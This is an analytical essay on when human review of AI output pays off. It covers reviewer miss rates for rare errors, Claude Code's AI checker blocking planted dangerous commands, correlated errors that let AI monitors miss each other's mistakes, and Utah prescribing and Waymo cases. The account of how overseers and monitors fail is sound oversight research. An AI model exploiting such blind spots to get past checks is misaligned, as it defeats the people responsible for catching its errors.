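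*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which means noticing signs of trouble, from intervention, which requires the opportunity and resources to stop or change what the system does. Someone who has to click "approve" without time to read provides neither. Companies rely heavily on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on people to evaluate their work.

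A quick sanity check takes seconds and no special knowledge, while an expert review takes minutes or hours because the expert has to work through the problem. Only the expert is likely to catch a wrong drug dose. A sanity check should be enough for absurd errors, since nearly anyone would get the task right, but only if the reviewer does the task. If an AI answers that five mugs have no steam and the correct number is four, a reviewer who doesn't count the mugs can't know the answer is wrong.

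### A break-even rule

Checking an output is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its expected cost:

- p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × H

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and L is the loss avoided by catching one. C is the cost of one review, f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects, and H is the harm from each of those rejections. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses a similar model for people who correct an AI's labels. In that model, the chance that a label is wrong and gets through is p × (1 − d).

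Suppose a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each output, which costs $1. The reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. Each wrong rejection costs $5, so a check costs about $1.05 on average. The table shows the average savings per check if an error costs $50, such as a mistaken refund, or $1 million, such as the loss of a company's main database.

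| Error rate | Average saving per check, $50 error | Average saving per check, $1 million error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $2.00 | $40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.04 | $800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.0004 | $8 |

For the $50 error, the check pays for itself only at the highest error rate. For the $1 million error, it pays for itself at all three rates, but at 1 in 100,000 the margin is small enough that the result depends on the other assumptions. If the reviewer caught 10% of errors instead of 80%, the saving would be $1, less than the check costs. The check would also lose money if each wrong rejection cost $1,000, for example by delaying an urgent and legitimate payment, because at that error rate the reviewer rejects about 1,250 correct outputs for every error caught.

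The table assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors however rare they are. Experiments suggest otherwise.

### How people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

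Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six. The settings also differed in other ways, but radiologists would probably take more care in the clinic, where the cases seemed to be real patients.

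Detection may fall much further when targets are rarer still. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed data from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. But the errors in the last two rows of the table are even rarer than 0.15%, or about 1 in 670.

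*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say there was no target, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not measurably change.

A simple model shows how a reviewer can miss a larger share of errors when errors become rare. Suppose the reviewer's suspicion of each output is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for correct outputs, a mean of 2 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A reviewer who rejects everything above 1 misses 16% of the errors and wrongly rejects 16% of the correct outputs. If errors become rare and the reviewer raises the threshold to 2, the misses rise to 50% and the wrong rejections fall to 2%. Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious lowers the threshold again, so the reviewer catches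 more errors but also rejects more correct outputs.

The laboratory results may overstate the problem for AI review. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that researchers published only the striking results. The shift was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, but reviewers of AI output often don't find out. On the other hand, few of the studies tested rates below 1%, where reliable AI systems would be.

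Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets, which affects the remedy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who seldom see a target start to answer too fast, and can catch many of their misses if they can correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of experiments that tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done helped, and it also increased false alarms.

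Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A company could instead reject an output whenever any reviewer objects. Three independent reviewers who each catch 49% of errors would together catch 87%, but they would cost three times as much as one and wrongly reject nearly three times as many correct outputs.

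### How people review AI output

Studies of people reviewing AI actions have found similar failures. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

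In the example of the $1 million error that occurs once in 100,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves $1.36 per check on average, slightly more than the check costs. If the reviewer catches only 5%, the average saving is $0.50 and the check isn't worth making.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces their approval. Its figures from real use are less bleak. Users approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans. People seem to pay more attention when they face a real choice than when they have to approve routine steps.

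People can miss errors even when errors are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python complete six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, so expertise helped but did not make review dependable.

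Participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail. A visible failure also seemed to make them briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one correct output may be enough to make a reviewer less careful.

Seeing the AI's answer can also change the reviewer's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's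 two most likely answers did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 questions it had got wrong.

One remedy is to have the reviewer answer before seeing the AI's answer. That takes as much work as having a person do the task, which is fine for counting mugs but defeats the purpose of using AI for a day's worth of programming. Better displays may not be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin et al. (2026) designed a new way to present an agent's steps that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly improved their final accuracy.

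### Paying people to stay alert

An employer can pay reviewers to be careful, but the price depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final output is correct. Careful review takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents, and it catches 80% of errors, while careless review catches none. If the AI's error rate is p, careful review raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.8 × p, so the bonus has to be more than $0.50 ÷ (0.8 × p). That minimum is $12.50 at an error rate of 1 in 20, $625 at 1 in 1,000 and $62,500 at 1 in 100,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that in general, if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

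Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that a company might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The company could probably keep reviewers engaged more cheaply by planting errors among the real outputs and paying the reviewer for each one caught. If one output in 20 contains a planted error, a bonus of $12.50 is again about enough, whatever the real error rate.

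Planting errors also means that reviewers encounter errors more often. Epping and colleagues tested something close to this on a platform where people label medical images. Labellers got feedback on some images, whose answers were already known. When half of these images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, they missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the other images. Evans and colleagues suggested planting known cases to measure radiologists' performance in normal work. In AI review, planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult because the errors that matter most may be of a kind nobody has seen yet.

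### Results for people and AI together

Across many kinds of work, adding a person to an AI has often lowered performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. Combinations scored roughly 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g) below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. They tended to do better than either when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

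*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same team, covers 420 papers on generative AI such as language models. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with small human audits, so the data may contain mistakes. But the 2024 analysis reached a similar result from an almost entirely different set of studies, which makes a large mistake in the overall pattern less likely.

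An AI that rarely errs will usually outperform its human reviewer, so these results suggest that the review will lower average accuracy. The review can still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents cost far more than the ones it introduces. Suppose an AI is right 99.9% of the time, and a reviewer catches half its errors but spoils 0.5% of its correct outputs. Accuracy falls to about 99.45%. But if an AI error costs $1 million and a spoiled output costs $5, the reviewer prevents $500 of expected losses per output and causes less than three cents of harm. The experiments measured average performance across many forms of collaboration, so they provide little evidence about a reviewer whose only job is to stop disasters.

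Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits with the fact that people and models tend to make different errors. A person may add more by reading the pictures than by approving the finished report.

### A second AI as the checker

Anthropic replaces the user's approval with a second AI that reviews each command. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and it did not get worse as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed.

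Adding the human testers to the AI checker would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Of the 116 commands that the AI let through, the testers caught six, or 5%. They caught 13.6% of all the commands, so they did worse than usual on the ones the AI missed.

An AI checker that misses one planted command in nine still leaves a lot of risk. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) warns that OpenAI's similar checker does not guarantee security.

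The experiment also did not test whether a model can catch Claude's own mistakes, because researchers had planted the commands. A model may miss another model's mistake if both share the blind spot that caused it.

Suppose a model answers 100,000 four-option questions and gets 1,000 wrong. A second model that is right 95% of the time answers the same questions, and a person looks at every disagreement. The person never sees an error if both models give the same wrong answer. In the first column of the table, the second model's errors are independent of the first's, and it picks among the three wrong options at random. In the second column, it also gets half of the first model's missed questions wrong, and on 60% of those it gives the same wrong answer as the first model.

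| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both models get wrong | 50 | 500 |
| Errors that get through | 17 | 300 |
| Correct answers the second model disputes | 4,950 | 4,500 |

The second model is equally accurate in both cases, but overlap lets through about 18 times as many errors.

The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When one model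 graded the others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it shared.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for chance. Its simplest form is:

- overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree, in this measure, when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, their overlap is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the models' probabilities. Among 130 models, overlap rose with accuracy.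 AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

Both studies probably overstate the problem somewhat. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Faulty keys distort the results of the best models most, so they could account for part of the rise in shared errors as models become more accurate. They could also account for some of the 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models failed in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024). Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random. But these shared errors still matter, because a checker may fall for the same tempting answer.

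None of these studies covers the models of late 2026, but those models' failures on Humanity's First Exam also overlapped across companies. A person may be a better check there than a second model, since people do best on the visual tasks where models do worst. The testers' poor record with dangerous commands doesn't rule this out, because judging a command takes technical knowledge that counting mugs doesn't require.

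### Repeated answers, software tests and proofs

For many tasks, the cheapest checker is a software test rather than a person or a second model. A test can run for a tiny fraction of a cent, which changes the break-even rule. Suppose a test costs $0.0001 per output and catches half of all errors. If 1 in 100,000 outputs contains an error that costs $50, the test saves an average of $0.00025 per output, so it is worth running as long as it almost never rejects a correct output. If each wrong rejection costs $5, the test breaks even at about three wrong rejections per 100,000 outputs. A simple rule, such as that a refund may not exceed the purchase price, can meet that standard.

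Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed every supplied test, so participants had to find them by reading the code or devising new test cases.

Formal proof goes further, because a proof-checking program verifies every logical step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but for Fermat's Last Theorem the statement is only a few lines, while the proof is very long. The method works for mathematics and for software with a precise specification, but not for questions like how many mugs are in a photograph.

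Repeating the question works on almost any task, but it reveals only the errors that vary between tries. It can still make a human check worthwhile by showing the reviewer where to look. Suppose a model is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, and repeated tries disagree on half of its wrong answers and 1% of its right ones. A reviewer who reads only the outputs with disagreements sees about 1% of the total, and about one in 21 of those is wrong. That error rate is close to the one in the first row of the break-even table, where checking paid even for a $50 error. Under the same assumptions about the reviewer, using repeated tries this way pays if they cost less than about 0.9 cents per output.

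The success of a human check depends on how well the flags pick out errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A model's own confidence may be a poor flag, since Rabanser and colleagues found that the confidence of the agents they tested barely distinguished successes from failures.

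*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this division of labour for the main US food-aid programme. An AI flags likely payment errors and a person reviews each flag. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that four in five flags are correct, and that reviewers fix 80% of the flagged errors. Most cases the reviewers see then contain errors, so rarity is no longer a problem for them, but only 64% of the detectable errors get fixed. The AI never flags some types of error, so people can find those only by reviewing unflagged cases too.

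## Whether the case for human checks is temporary

If absurd errors keep getting rarer, there may eventually be too few left for human checks to be worth the trouble. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reason for human checks is that AI systems make absurd errors.
2. Scale and reasoning training make these errors ever rarer.
3. Below some error rate, a check costs more than it saves.
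4. Therefore, human checks should end once systems get below that rate.

Few people defend the whole argument in this form, but companies and governments already act on parts of it. Anthropic has made Claude Code rely by default on an AI checker instead of the user's approval, and Utah is letting companies phase doctors out of some prescribing.

### Whether absurd errors are the reason for checks

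The first premise is too narrow. Reviewers also look for ordinary errors, such as a wrong drug dose, and some of those will remain even if absurd errors disappear. So the argument applies at most to quick sanity checks, not to expert review.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) also object to the premise, arguing in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI mistakes need new safeguards because they are so unlike human ones, not because they are especially frequent or severe. Existing safeguards suit human mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because people slip up when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none stays inside the patient. People's mistakes also cluster by topic. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Schneier and Sanders say that language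 models make mistakes at seemingly random points and sound just as confident as when they are right.

Later evidence supports only part of this. Most failures on Humanity's First Exam involved pictures, and models from different companies tended to fail the same questions, so the errors are less random than they looked in early 2025. But the errors are still hard for people to anticipate because they are concentrated in tasks that people do best.

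This strangeness matters to the break-even rule mainly because it can raise the loss from each error. Accounting controls will usually catch two swapped digits, because bookkeepers have always made that mistake, but they may not catch a payment that a model sent to the bank named in the letterhead instead of to the supplier. If no later step catches an unfamiliar kind of error, its rate has to fall further before a human check is no longer worth its cost.

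Even so, Schneier and Sanders argue for safeguards in general more than for human reviewers. They suggest asking a model the same question in several slightly different ways and combining the answers. They also suggest training models to make more humanlike mistakes, so that existing safeguards work on them. That could make a quick sanity check less useful, because humanlike mistakes tend to look plausible.

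### Past forecasts about hallucination

The second premise is a forecast, and forecasts about hallucination have a mixed record. In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Nieman Lab. Two months later, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will* (O'Brien, 2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender saying the opposite: "This isn't fixable." She thought the problem lay in using the technology for jobs it doesn't suit.

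Suleyman's deadline was too early. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 gave false answers to a third of the questions on PersonQA. That September, a corrected version of a report for the Australian government replaced one with faulty citations. Willison (2025) classed the case as AI misuse. In November, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones on AA-Omniscience.

However, Bender's remark was a poor guide to how much models would improve. The hallucination rate of Google's models on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% to 4% in about a year. "Not fixable" may still be literally true, since no developer has eliminated hallucination.

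Neither forecast included a measurable error rate, so both are hard to score and of little use to someone deciding whether to keep a human check. Manifold's play-money betting market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* has the same weakness, because its creator will decide what counts as fixed. Traders put the chance at 40% in February 2026.

The mathematician Atsushi Suzuki takes a position between the two. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki argues that a model bound to fail on some inputs can still hardly ever fail in practice, if those inputs are improbable enough. This is the most defensible version of the second premise, and it fits the steady improvement on easy questions. But an input is improbable only relative to what people usually send. An opponent who knows of a bad input can send it every time, and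 the evidence from altered images and Go gives little reason to expect that scale will eliminate such inputs.

### Whether checks stop paying

The third premise follows from the break-even rule if only the error rate falls. In practice, as errors become rarer, reviewers also catch a smaller share of them, so a check can stop being worthwhile sooner than it would at a fixed detection rate.

The stakes also tend to rise, because people give more important jobs to systems they trust more, and higher stakes make checks more valuable. Suppose a company uses a model for $50 refunds, and starts using it for $5,000 supplier payments once its error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The expected loss per payment is 5 cents, the same as it was per refund, so a reviewer who catches the same share of errors is worth as much as before. The company can reasonably stop checking refunds, but it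 now has payments to check. The premise can therefore be true of every task without human checks ever ending overall.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a sufficiently reliable agent could work alone, but doubt that agents built on language models will be that reliable soon. The disagreement is then about when an agent becomes reliable enough, and someone has to be able to tell when it has.

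### How much error-free use is enough

Suppose a system has handled n cases without an error. The rule of three gives a limit on how high its error rate could be: with 95% confidence, the rate is below about 3/n. To see why, let p be the error rate. If the cases are independent, the chance of n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
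- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

A system with an error rate above about 3/n would get through n cases without an error less than 5% of the time. So 300 error-free cases put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 1%, and 3,000 put it at about 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower. A single error in n cases raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

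A case with no reported error may still contain one that reviewers missed. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after n approvals without a reported problem becomes 3/(d × n). At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, 3,000 such approvals show only that the error rate is below about 0.7%.

This limit can be combined with the break-even rule. Let L be the loss from an error and K the average cost of a check, including wrong rejections. The check stops paying when the error rate falls below K/(d × L). Setting that equal to the limit gives the number of apparently error-free cases that would justify removing the check:

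- n ≈ 3 × L/K

The detection rate d cancels out because a careless reviewer makes the check less valuable and a clean record less informative by the same proportion.

At the earlier figure of $1.05 per check, about 143 clean cases would be enough if an error costs $50, but about 2.9 million would be needed if it costs $1 million. An office that handles 10,000 cases a month would take 24 years to collect that many, and it would have stopped using that model long before then.

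The formula requires too many clean cases when people would notice errors without a reviewer. A company will notice that it has lost its main database, so a clean record is better evidence that such errors are rare. If reviewers would catch only 5% of these errors, about 143,000 clean cases would be enough to justify doing without reviewers. Good testing before a system goes into use can also reduce the number needed.

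### When a clean record stops being evidence

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so distribution shift can invalidate its estimate however long the clean record is. Suppose a company's model reads 3,000 typed invoices correctly, which puts its error rate below about 0.1%. The company then takes over a business where 5% of the invoices are handwritten, and the model always misreads handwriting. Its error rate on the new business's invoices is about 5%, or 50 times the limit calculated from typed invoices alone.

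Repetition causes a similar problem. If the 3,000 invoices all use the same 50 layouts, they may provide little more evidence than 50 independent cases, because a strong model tends to get a given question right every time or wrong every time.

Updating the model also weakens the evidence, because the record describes the old version. Newer versions are usually better, but not on every task, and GPT-5's first two successors did worse than GPT-5 on the car wash question. This is a problem for the argument that checks are temporary, because the updates that make errors rarer also replace the systems whose records people have collected. A company can cheaply recover some of the evidence by running the new version on old cases with known answers.

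Ordinary use provides almost no evidence that a system is reliable against an opponent. Years of ordinary games against KataGo did not reveal how easily a trained attacker could beat it. The rule of three limits the average error rate over the cases that come up in ordinary use, so the limit does not apply when an opponent chooses the cases.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing almost exactly this question. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatment after a questionnaire and a face scan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. The last column of the table applies the rule of three, assuming that no serious adverse events occur and that the second stage ends at 500 patients in total.

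| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Limit on the rate of serious events at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two of them approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | – |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. After the first 100 patients, humans no longer review outputs before they take effect.

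A limit of 0.6% is not very reassuring by itself, because it would allow 60 serious events among 10,000 patients. By the formula above, 500 clean cases justify ending a check only if an error costs less than about 170 times as much as the check, or about $1,700 if a physician's review costs $10. Irritated skin probably costs less than that, and a serious reaction costs more. The better argument for the pilot is that acne treatment is already unlikely to cause serious harm, which is partly why Nolla chose it. The trial adds some evidence for this, but 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that can easily kill.

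The 95% agreement target does not measure how often the AI makes absurd errors, because physicians also disagree with each other. In an older Utah pilot, an AI made by the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had found 97% of the renewals appropriate. This record would miss a 95% target by the first count and meet it by the second. Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, although the state has started an independent one. An agreement rate of around 95% is also much too coarse to reveal an absurd error that happens once in 1,000 prescriptions.

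The monthly 10% sample in the third stage is well suited to finding errors that recur. A mistake that affects one patient has a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. If the AI makes the same mistake with 50 patients, the chance that at least one case appears is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The errors that remain in the strongest models seem to be mostly consistent, so sampling should find many of them, but only after some patients have received the wrong treatment.

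Physicians have objected to this kind of phased withdrawal. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), on the grounds that a physician still approved every renewal. That is a good answer to worries about the pilot's first phase, but the later phases remove that check. The department promises that the AI must prove safe before those phases begin. It says clinicians will then review renewals soon after they are issued in the second phase and check random samples in the third.

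Utah's planned trial is longer than Nolla's. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If no serious events occur, the upper limit on their rate is 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so Utah has not rushed to remove the check.

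The state's update also distinguishes ordinary patients from people trying to exploit the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but that outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office responds that typical users are unlikely to come to harm and that the system cannot dispense controlled substances. If patients may lie to get a drug, more months without an incident among honest ones won't settle whether the AI is safe. Blocking controlled substances is sensible because it limits what patients can gain by lying.

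### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo long ago removed the human check from its robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The company reports that over 271 million miles they had 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026.

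An independent study by IIHS, an American road safety institute, reached a similar result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The second figure varied a lot by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

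Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. This is a serious objection to keeping human checks until absurd errors disappear. A machine that makes some absurd errors can still be the better choice if the alternative is a person who does more harm.

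In 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the intrusions an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). These look like absurd errors, because attentive drivers rarely enter a closed work zone and Waymo's cars handle much harder situations in city traffic. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) adds that they continued after Waymo had made changes in response to similar incidents in May.

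The incidents at freeway closures are consistent with the crash figures. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. If so, the incidents don't count as injury crashes. An average over all driving is also a poor measure of performance in a rare setting. If one mile in 100,000 passes a freeway closure, a car could enter every closure it meets and still behave properly on 99.999% of its miles.

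Shared software makes such errors worse than the same number of human errors. When one driver misreads a closure, the next will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars all rely on much the same software, so every car that comes to the same place may repeat one car's mistake. Three cars are too few to prove this, but it is what one would expect from consistent errors.

Putting a person back in every car would be a poor remedy. IIHS notes that drivers who supervise partly automated cars get tired of watching and trust the technology too much, and a supervisor might wait years for a closure. California instead withdrew permission only for freeways, where the cars had failed. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, and the company planned to keep testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*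 (2026). The human check therefore returned only for freeways, and only until Waymo can show that it has fixed the problem.

This points to a mistake in the argument's conclusion, which treats ending human checks as one decision about a whole system. A regulator can end a check in some settings, keep it in others and restore it when something goes wrong. To do that, it has to know how often things go wrong. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others.

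### Accountability and legal duties

Some reasons for human checks don't depend on error rates. A patient who gets the wrong medicine may want somebody to answer for it. A doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose the right to practise, and with it a career, which a program doesn't have. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah's renewal pilot amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license", according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

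The usual reply is that accountability requires a responsible person or company, not a review of every output. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. American courts likewise punish lawyers who file invented citations, whichever program wrote them, but lawyers are free to use software to check for such citations.

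European law mostly takes this approach too. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a watchlist, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were originally due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

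A legal duty to keep a human check gives a company a reason to keep it, but lawmakers can change the law, so the duty doesn't establish that the check should be permanent. Lawmakers need a separate reason to keep the duty in place. For face matching, one reason is that a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. The strength of that reason depends on how often false matches happen and how much harm they cause.

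The reply is weaker when the harm is too large for anyone to compensate. A company with $5 million in assets that risks causing $500 million of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, so liability alone gives the company too little reason to be careful. Naming a responsible person also achieves little unless that person sees samples of the output and reports of complaints, and has the authority to switch the system off.

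People affected by a decision may also want a human to hear their side, even if the AI is more accurate than any official. European data protection law gives them a right to this for some fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Better models don't remove this reason for human involvement, but it requires people to review only contested decisions, and most decisions would not be contested.
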